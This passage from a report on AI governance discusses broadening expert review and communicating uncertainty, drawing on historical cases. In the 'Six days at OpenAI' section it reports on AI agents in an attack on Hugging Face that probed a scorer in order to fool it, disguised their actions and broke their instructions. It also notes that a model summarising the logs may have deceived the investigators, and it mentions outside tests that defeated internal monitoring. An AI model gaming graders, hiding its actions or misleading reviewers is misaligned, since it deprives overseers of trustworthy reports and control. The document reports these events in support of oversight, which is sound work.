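Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed requiring companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model was about to cross an agreed capability threshold. That would put the burden on developers, but the proposal does not specify who would enforce it. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) adds that OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on how well a model predicts text, and that outsiders cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published for its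 own models.

Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported that the proposals met a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quoted Representative Greg Casar, who thinks that slowing down is not enough. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. If their bill passed, courts would still have to decide which systems it covered, and the answer could again depend on whether the government had to prove that a system was uncontrollable or the developer had to prove that it was controllable.

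## Does wider review improve the assessment?

Whether a developer has to prove safety or a government has to prove danger, someone must check the evidence. For frontier AI, the developer's own staff still do much of the checking. Supporters of post-normal science would add reviewers from other disciplines and people whom the decision affects. Three claims are involved:

1. Wider review finds errors that specialists miss.
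2. It makes decisions more legitimate, so that even people who dislike a decision have reason to accept it.
3. It leads to better decisions.

Evidence for one claim isn't automatically evidence for the others. Reviewers could find a serious error that officials then ignore. Residents could help choose the site of a waste dump and accept the result, but the dump could still leak.

### Sheep farmers in Cumbria

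In May 1986, rain carried radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England. That June the British government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep there, and expected the ban to last three weeks. Its scientists thought the caesium would soon bind to the soil, so that grass could not take it up. Caesium does this in lowland clay, but plants can still absorb it from the acid, peaty soil of the hills. The sheep kept eating it, and officials did not lift the last restrictions until 2012.

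The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed the farmers for *Misunderstood Misunderstanding* (1992) and found that they had noticed other official mistakes early. Officials advised them to keep lambs in the valleys until contamination fell, but the farmers knew this would use up grass they needed later. Scientists also fenced sheep into small plots to test whether spreading a mineral on the ground would reduce contamination. The farmers warned that sheep accustomed to open hillsides would lose condition when fenced in and spoil the results. The scientists went ahead anyway, then abandoned the experiment for much the same reason.

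This is good evidence for the first claim, because the farmers identified particular errors before events confirmed them. But their knowledge was about sheep and farms, and the mistake about the soil was discovered mainly because radiation readings stayed high. Wynne's study covers one episode in which several local objections were right, so it can't show how often such objections are right. It also gives little support to the third claim, because the officials mostly ignored the advice.

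### A citizens' board in Cambridge

In 1976, while biologists were still arguing about recombinant DNA, Harvard University planned a laboratory for some of the riskier experiments. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, suspended such work and appointed a review board of local residents. Its members included a nurse, a doctor, a structural engineer and the owner of a heating-oil business, but none worked with recombinant DNA. Over about four months they questioned scientists on both sides and held a mock trial.

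In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended allowing the research under the federal guidelines with extra safeguards, including a city committee to oversee the work and a requirement that laboratories check whether their organisms resisted common antibiotics. The council turned the recommendations into law the following month.

The board's work mainly supports the claim that wider review makes decisions more legitimate. A bitter local dispute ended in rules that both the university and the council could accept, and biotechnology companies later settled in the city. The board's work also shows that people without specialist training can follow a technical argument if they have enough time. There is less evidence that the board found errors in the scientists' estimates or improved the decision. The federal authorities relaxed their own guidelines as researchers learned more, so the board's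 additional safeguards may have been unnecessary.

### Studies of many cases

In *The Quality of Stakeholder-Based Decisions* (2002), Thomas Beierle analysed 239 published cases in which members of the public or interest groups took part in American environmental decisions. He looked for signs that participants had improved on existing plans, contributed new information or ideas, and had access to technical help. Most cases with relevant evidence showed such signs. Intensive methods, such as consensus-seeking negotiations, generally did better than methods that gave participants less to do.

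Beierle could use only what the original researchers had recorded, and they may have preferred to write about successes. He could not compare each decision with what officials would have decided alone. Consensus is also an imperfect measure of quality, because a group can reach it by leaving the hardest question off the agenda.

A US National Research Council panel reviewed a wider range of evidence, including experiments on small groups, in *Public Participation in Environmental Assessment and Decision Making* (2008). It concluded that well-run participation improves the quality and legitimacy of decisions, and that badly run participation can make matters worse. This conclusion would be impossible to refute if people judged how well participation was run by its results. The panel partly avoided this problem by describing good practice separately, for instance giving participants enough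 resources and committing the agency to use what they produce.

Few of the studies followed decisions long enough to see whether the environment or people's health improved. The panel therefore had to judge quality largely by how people made a decision, for example whether they considered the relevant facts and values. This evidence supports the first two claims much better than the third.

### Where should the circle end?

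Open review also gives organised interests a way to manufacture doubt. An American tobacco company wrote in a 1969 internal memo, "Doubt is our product." Since 2002, people have been able to ask US agencies to correct information they consider unreliable. An industry-funded group used this procedure to challenge the evidence that the weedkiller atrazine disrupts hormones in frogs, arguing that there was no officially accepted test for this effect. The Environmental Protection Agency then gave the same reason for declining to regulate atrazine. The objection was accurate, so it was difficult to dismiss as a delaying tactic.

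Similar patterns appear in public comments on American tobacco rules. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2017 study by Natalie Hemmerich and others, which found that opponents of the rules relied more than supporters did on sources that lacked peer review or had conflicts of interest.

In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans asked how widely review should extend. They pointed out that the Cumbrian farmers were experts through experience rather than formal training. On this reading, the case supports including people with relevant experience, whatever their qualifications, but not everyone. Collins and Evans would let only people with that experience settle technical questions, while all citizens could take part in the political decision about what to do.

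Wynne objected that someone first has to decide which questions are technical. In Cumbria, scientists might ask when the lambs would be safe to eat, while a farmer might ask whether the farm could survive until then. The first question has a technical answer, but choosing it over the second is a judgement about whose losses matter. Collins and Evans' distinction still helps once people have agreed on the question, because anyone may have a view on how much cancer risk is acceptable, but not everyone is qualified to measure caesium in a lamb.

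### Reviewing the science of AI

More than 30 people wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and outside specialists reviewed the early drafts. A consolidated draft then went to representatives nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, to a group of senior advisers, and to reviewers from industry and civil society. Bengio and colleagues considered the comments and decided which to use.

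The process included people who disagree sharply about AI. Kapoor was a writer, and Narayanan and Hinton were senior advisers. Reviewers came from 18 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and from about 30 organisations listed as civil society. Many of these 30 were research institutes or think tanks, one, NASSCOM, represents India's technology companies, and none was a trade union or a patients' group.

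After consultation, the team narrowed this edition to risks that arise at the frontier of AI. It left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the previous edition had covered. This allowed more detail on the remaining risks, but people outside the field may already have experienced several of the omitted harms. If the team published the reviewers' comments and its replies, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does, readers could see how much the reviewers influenced such choices.

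The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a broader remit, and Bengio and colleagues intend their report to complement its work. The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026, over the objections of the United States. The members serve as individuals, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. They are supposed to summarise the evidence annually without prescribing policy, and their first report was due in time for a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva in July 2026. The panel's breadth may give its findings more legitimacy in countries without large AI companies. But its members are also experts, so the panel mainly widens the range of countries and disciplines represented.

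### Six days at OpenAI

Investigators from outside OpenAI have also examined a single incident. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe how two METR employees and a researcher from the non-profit Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack. They worked at OpenAI for six days and received:

- more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged;
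- about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning;
- in-depth conversations with nine OpenAI researchers;
- free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, but no payment.

They found that press accounts were wrong about the agents' motive. The agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They were not trying to steal the answers to their cybersecurity test, because they had already worked out how to generate them. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, and about 7% of the records contained actions that agents had deliberately disguised.

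Forlini (2026) writes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's own report covered a longer period and described the company's failure to notice the attack. OpenAI's report omitted the exact prompt, but Wijk and colleagues reported that the instructions told agents to use only one intended flaw, so the agents knew they were breaking the rules.

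The investigators' findings changed when they got access to more records. During their first two visits, they had only about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied a much fuller set, and they substantially revised their report. For instance, they had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a project, but it was part of an agent's name.

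The investigators could not run the main model involved, which METR considers necessary for a thorough investigation, according to The Decoder. The agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its response to the attack. OpenAI could also remove almost any non-public information from the report, though the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they noted in the text.

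Most of the records were too long for the three investigators to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes, and one of its summaries obscured the fact that an agent's behaviour was malicious. The investigators could not rule out that it had deceived them. They also acknowledged that fear of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders had influenced some of their editorial decisions, but they stood by their conclusions.

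Hugging Face, the affected party, contributed evidence that neither OpenAI nor the investigators had published. Forlini notes that Hugging Face's 29 July account contained code and evidence from its systems that OpenAI's report lacked. Like the sheep farmers, Hugging Face knew its own systems better than the visiting experts did.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Amodei and Altman promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. More than 100 people soon signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signers wanted evaluators to control their own reports, disclose the terms of their access, and have no other significant business with the company.

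Anthropic's first choice was the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that each partner expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. It also acknowledged that no standards yet existed for access or reporting. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the two companies already ran a joint business group. That relationship is hard to reconcile with the letter's condition on other business. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) added that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its results.

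According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, people familiar with the talks said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over evaluators' reports as late as 5 October. Anthropic told Reuters that this did not describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI denied seeking approval over whole reports and said that it removed only confidential information. A developer may have good reason to withhold a trade secret, but outsiders may need that detail to judge the risk.

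On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four evaluators:

| Evaluator | Main task |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models try to undermine their developer's control |
| METR | Assess alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | Look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Goodfire | Analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

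The terms vary. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, while Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as promising access to source code, training data and monitoring systems where an evaluation needs them.

Critics think this falls short of an employee's access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that evaluators could ask to speak to other employees and that it expected to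 deepen the relationships. Mother Jones (*OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026) also objects that OpenAI can often approve the members of the research teams.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but agrees that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. The restriction on conversations seems especially damaging. If visiting scientists in Cumbria had spoken only to people on an official list, they might never have met the farmer who knew how fences affected sheep. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo may publicly explain the limits on its work, a useful concession because readers will at least know what it could not check.

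The four had only just started by the end of November, so the best evidence comes from earlier reviews. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and a Redwood researcher had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring and had found several new weaknesses. A similar exercise at Anthropic in March also found new ones. These results support the claim that outsiders find errors, but these outsiders were specialists in much the same field.

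### Comments on proposed rules

Anyone can comment on a proposed federal rule in the United States, so public comment could reach affected people more easily. Tran and colleagues studied whether businesses were overwhelming regulators with technical material. They collected 13,698 comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information, then used AI models to help identify the evidence in 2,664 of them.

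They found little sign of this. At equal length, comments from universities and civil society groups contained more than twice as many citations as those from businesses. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles. Some organisations relied heavily on their own work, and 38 of the 779 commenters made 55% of all self-citations. But these 38 included universities and civil society groups as well as companies. About 42% of the research citations were to papers that had not yet passed peer review.

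Civil society groups cited many kinds of source, so Tran and colleagues interpret them as "honest brokers", who widen the range of options. The citations alone can't establish this, since a campaigner can cite a court ruling, a news story and a journal article that all support the same policy. The researchers also suggest that businesses may have been trying to delay regulation, but a shortage of citations doesn't show that they were. The researchers acknowledge that they did not examine why people cited a source or how the source affected regulators.

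The study also shows little about what affected people know. It excluded 10,452 comments of less than two pages, about three-quarters of the total, and most of these came from individuals. It also removed near-identical letters from organised campaigns, including some from artists who said they were losing clients to AI systems trained on their work. These exclusions made sense for a study of citations, but they would also have removed a Cumbrian farmer's warning about fences, which would have fitted on one page and cited nothing.

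Even a comment that regulators read may change little. Tran and colleagues cite Alexander Love's analysis of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Some of those comments may have deserved rejection, so the figure doesn't measure how often agencies ignored good advice.

### Affected people or more experts?

Most wider review of frontier AI so far consists of adding experts:

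| Review | Who joined the process | Role of affected people |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Scientists, government nominees, companies and policy groups | Mostly indirect, through civil society groups |
| UN panel | Experts from many countries | No direct role as reviewers |
| Hugging Face investigation | Three AI safety researchers | The victim published its own evidence |
| Embedded evaluators | Technical specialists and a consultancy | None so far, though Anthropic is talking to Hugging Face |
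| Public comments | Anyone who writes | Direct, but with uncertain influence |

Some tasks, such as finding flaws in the software that monitors AI agents, may require more experts. But a government does not learn how patients would weigh a delayed treatment against a small risk of disaster by adding METR to a review.

A fair test would also have to separate the effect of wider knowledge from the effect of having more reviewers. Suppose an assessment contains 20 errors, some of which specialists cannot spot because those errors concern hospitals or farms. Each reviewer has an independent 30% chance of noticing each error in their own field. Five specialists and five affected people would find about 16.6 errors between them, however the errors were divided between the two groups' fields. Ten specialists would find more if at most two errors lay outside their field, and fewer if three or more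 did. The case for including affected people therefore depends on how many errors specialists cannot spot.

Researchers could test whether wider review helps by planting errors in copies of real assessments and randomly assigning the copies to specialist or mixed groups of the same size, with the same time and documents. They should count false objections as well as errors found. If specialists found 50% of the planted errors and mixed groups found 65%, the researchers would need about 170 planted errors for each type of group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need more if groups that found one error were more likely to find others.

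Researchers could test legitimacy by showing each group's decision to people who would lose from it and asking whether they accepted it as fair. Testing whether the decisions were better would take longer, because the researchers would need to know the outcomes. They could use past decisions about obscure chemicals or medical devices, and give each group only the evidence available at the time. Those hazards would be much smaller than a global catastrophe, so affected people would probably have more relevant experience of them than of an unprecedented AI disaster.

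## How should provisional conclusions be stated and revised?

After reviewers have checked an assessment, someone has to tell officials and the public what the assessors found and how sure they are. A provisional conclusion is a finding that people act on now, stated along with what would change it. Advisers disagree about whether to be this open about their doubts.

Some people are reluctant to state uncertainty because they fear that officials will treat it as an excuse to do nothing, or that the public will take it for incompetence. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) note in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* that journalists often leave scientific uncertainty out of their stories, and that doctors worry it will confuse patients. Osman and colleagues have argued that the push for openness about uncertainty "does more harm than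 good".

Other advisers think hiding doubt is riskier, because evidence about a new danger is likely to change. If officials claim to be certain and then reverse their advice, people may stop believing them on other subjects too.

### British beef

British vets identified BSE, or mad cow disease, in 1986. Scientists at first expected it to behave like scrapie, a sheep disease that was not known to infect people. In 1989 a government working party thought it most unlikely that BSE would affect human health, but warned that the consequences would be extremely serious if that judgment was wrong. That year the government banned cattle brains, spinal cords and some other organs from human food.

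The ban was a reasonable precaution against an improbable disaster, but ministers then told the public that beef was safe. In May 1990 researchers at Bristol University reported a BSE-like disease in a cat, suggesting that BSE could spread to other species. That year, according to The Irish Times' *Avoiding a health scare led on to a national tragedy*, the agriculture minister, John Gummer, fed a beefburger to his four-year-old daughter to show his confidence. On 20 March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably infected people. The human disease, variant CJD, has killed 178 people in Britain.

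Lord Phillips's public inquiry into BSE found that the government had not concealed the growing knowledge about the disease, but had never told the public that human infection had come to seem more likely (*Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry*, 2000). Some official statements also failed to explain that beef was safe only if slaughterhouses followed the precautions. People concluded that they could not catch BSE at all, which contributed to their sense of betrayal in 1996. According to the Irish Times' *Ministers, civil servants misled public on dangers*, the inquiry found that the government did not lie, but believed the risk was remote and was preoccupied with preventing alarm.

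The Independent quotes two of the inquiry's lessons: that "uncertainty can justify action", and that advisory committees should not water down their assessments for fear of alarming the public, as they had done repeatedly during the epidemic.

The BSE case shows that hiding doubt can backfire badly, but one case can't tell us how often it does. If BSE had turned out to be harmless to people, the same reassurances would probably have caused little anger, and nobody would have held an inquiry into them.

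### Does admitting doubt reduce trust?

Van der Bles and colleagues tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people in total. In the first, 1,122 people read about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a sentence saying that the figure was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower. They then rated their trust on seven-point scales:

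| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Figure only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Figure and range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Figure and verbal warning | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The differences between the first two rows could easily be due to chance. The verbal warning reduced trust in both the number and the writers.

The researchers combined the four experiments using *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of answers. A range reduced trust in the number by 0.15 and a verbal warning reduced it by 0.55. If the answers follow a bell curve, about 71% of people who saw only the number trusted it more than the average person who read the warning did. For the range, the share was about 56%. The effects on trust in the source were smaller, at 0.03 for a range and 0.21 for a warning.

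The researchers also ran a field experiment with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website. Adding a range of 3.7% to 4.1% to an unemployment rate of 3.9% made the rate seem less certain, but had no measurable effect on trust in the rate or the statisticians.

In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern among 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants read that about 17% of infected people aged 70 to 80 needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% reduced trust in the number by 0.15 points out of seven, while a verbal warning reduced it by 0.26. Only the warning clearly reduced trust in the source, by 0.12 points. In a second study, of 2,309 British adults, some participants read a forecast of 591 daily deaths. Adding a range as wide as 371 to 1,081 did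 not significantly reduce trust.

Kerr and colleagues cite a conflicting result from an earlier experiment, in which people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths instead of a single number expressed less trust in scientists generally. The experimenters concluded that giving a range might be more honest but eroded public confidence.

These results are a good reason to give a range instead of a vague warning, but they do not settle the advisers' dispute. Participants rated their trust soon after reading and never saw the figures overturned, so the experiments cannot show whether admitting doubt early protects trust when the advice changes. The experiments also did not measure inaction, which worries many advisers more than lost trust. The ranges participants saw were also far narrower than an honest range for an unprecedented disaster, which might run from 0.01% to 10%.

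### Confidence and likelihood

Climate scientists have a standard vocabulary for doubt. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, gave writers for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change two scales. Confidence describes how well supported a finding is. Writers judge whether the evidence is limited, medium or robust and whether agreement is low, medium or high, then choose one of five levels from "very low" to "very high" confidence. Likelihood describes how probable an outcome is:

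| Term | Probability |
|---|---:|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Writers should normally use a likelihood term for an outcome only if their confidence is high. If they don't know how likely an outcome is, they should not write "about as likely as not", because that means a probability of 33% to 66%. They must also explain which evidence led to each judgement, so that readers can trace it.

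"Low confidence that this technology could cause a disaster" means that the support for the finding is weak. Readers can easily mistake this for low probability, but the disaster could still be quite probable. The precaution in the earlier example about waiting costs 10 and would prevent a loss of 1,000, so it is worth its cost if the chance of disaster is above 1%. "Very unlikely" covers probabilities up to 10%, and most of that range is above 1%. Both phrases sound reassuring, but a government could reasonably take the precaution in either case.

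Mastrandrea and colleagues allow writers to report low-confidence findings only in areas of major concern, and ask them to explain why they included those findings.

The guidance also suggests rating a cause and its effect separately. In 1990, an official could have said with low confidence that BSE was unlikely to infect people, but with high confidence that any human disease it caused would probably be fatal. The severity of the possible disease explains why the government was removing cattle brains from food even though infection seemed unlikely.

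The lowest term on the IPCC's likelihood scale covers both a 0.9% chance and a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe, which could justify very different precautions. A numerical range is better if the evidence supports one, as the IPCC's guidance recommends. Researchers have also found that different groups of IPCC writers used the scale's terms inconsistently.

### Keeping a decision open

Officials can describe a finding as provisional and still make a decision that nobody ever revisits. They can prevent this in several ways:

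- **Review date:** somebody must re-examine the measure by a set day, but it stays in force if nobody does.
- **Expiry clause:** the measure ends on a set day unless somebody renews it.
- **Trigger:** a result chosen in advance reopens the question early.
- **Named party:** a particular person or body has the duty, the money and the access to evidence needed to reopen it.

The choice between a review date and an expiry clause matters most when officials miss the deadline. A ban on creating mirror bacteria would then stay in place under a review date but lapse under an expiry clause. The review date is safer in this case because a lapse could lead to an irreversible disaster, while few people would lose much from a longer ban. An expiry clause suits a restriction on a widely useful product with limited dangers, where forgetting to lift the restriction could do more harm than lifting it too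 soon.

Triggers, which adaptive pathways also use, can cause false alarms. Suppose a regulator tests an AI system every three months, and each test has an independent 5% chance of wrongly reporting a dangerous ability. Over two years, the chance of at least one false report is about 34%. It would make sense for the regulator to respond to a first positive result with a second test and temporary safeguards, and to impose stricter limits only if the second test confirms the result.

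*New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to limit an early release of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" while its capabilities were assessed. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July. A restriction is easier to end when officials have said what evidence they are waiting for.

The *International AI Safety Report* is a good example of regular revision. Its first edition appeared in January 2025 and its second in February 2026, with two shorter "key updates" in between. The first update, from October 2025, explained that AI was changing too quickly for a yearly publication to keep up (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025*). *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) noted that the best systems' time horizon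 had grown from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August that year.

The second key update, in November, covered safeguards and risk management. AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025) reported that the number of AI companies with risk management frameworks had more than doubled that year, though it was uncertain how well these worked. The 2026 edition opened with a list of developments since the previous one. Readers could learn more from a list of the earlier judgements that had changed, with the evidence for each change.

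In July 2026, the UN's scientific panel on AI labelled its first report preliminary, and it expects to publish a fuller one in 2027, according to The Indian Express' *Why the UN's first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*.

### When revision fails

Temporary measures can become permanent even if they have an expiry date. In 2001 the US Congress set 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent, and it extended the other two several times before they lapsed in 2020.

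A long extension can be justified. The restrictions on Cumbrian sheep lasted 26 years instead of three weeks because the caesium stayed in the grass. But officials have a reason to keep even an unnecessary restriction, because false alarms are less visible than missed dangers. Legislators could require fresh evidence for each renewal, which would also help with provisional measures in food law.

The opposite failure is to loosen a safety threshold as a technology approaches it. Changes to AI developers' policies have already raised this concern. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl describe one way it could happen without bad faith. People quickly get used to AI abilities that would have startled them a year earlier, so a threshold that once looked sensible may seem too strict, even though nobody has learned that those abilities are safe.

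A developer may have good reason to change a threshold, for example if researchers find that a test measures the wrong thing. To show that it was not simply accommodating its latest model, the developer could apply the new threshold only to later models. It could also publish the old and new wording together and ask an outside body to approve the change.

### One finding, written two ways

Suppose researchers test whether an invented AI model, Model K, helps people without training break into the control system of a water-treatment plant. They give 60 volunteers two days with a replica. Three of the 30 people with the model succeed, compared with one of the 30 without it. The difference could easily be due to chance, so an official announces:

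> Model K does not help novices attack water-treatment plants.

The trial was much too small to show this. The same result could support a provisional conclusion:

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| **Finding** | Model K may help novices break into these systems. Our best estimate is that it raises their success rate by 7 percentage points, but the effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of 8 points to a rise of 23. |
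| **Basis** | One trial with 60 volunteers and a replica plant. No tests on a working plant. |
| **Confidence** | Low. The evidence is limited, and outside reviewers disagree about how closely the replica resembles a real plant. |
| **Action** | The developer may release the model but must block requests for help with breaking into industrial control systems. Some engineers will have legitimate requests refused. |
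| **What would tighten it** | A larger trial in which the whole plausible range is above zero, or a confirmed break-in that relied on the model. Only vetted users would then have access. |
| **What would loosen it** | A larger trial in which the top of the plausible range is below 5 points. This would probably take at least 200 volunteers. The developer could then remove the block. |
| **Review** | The national cybersecurity agency must review the decision within six months, or within 14 days of any of the results above. The block ends after a year unless the agency renews it and publishes its reasons. |
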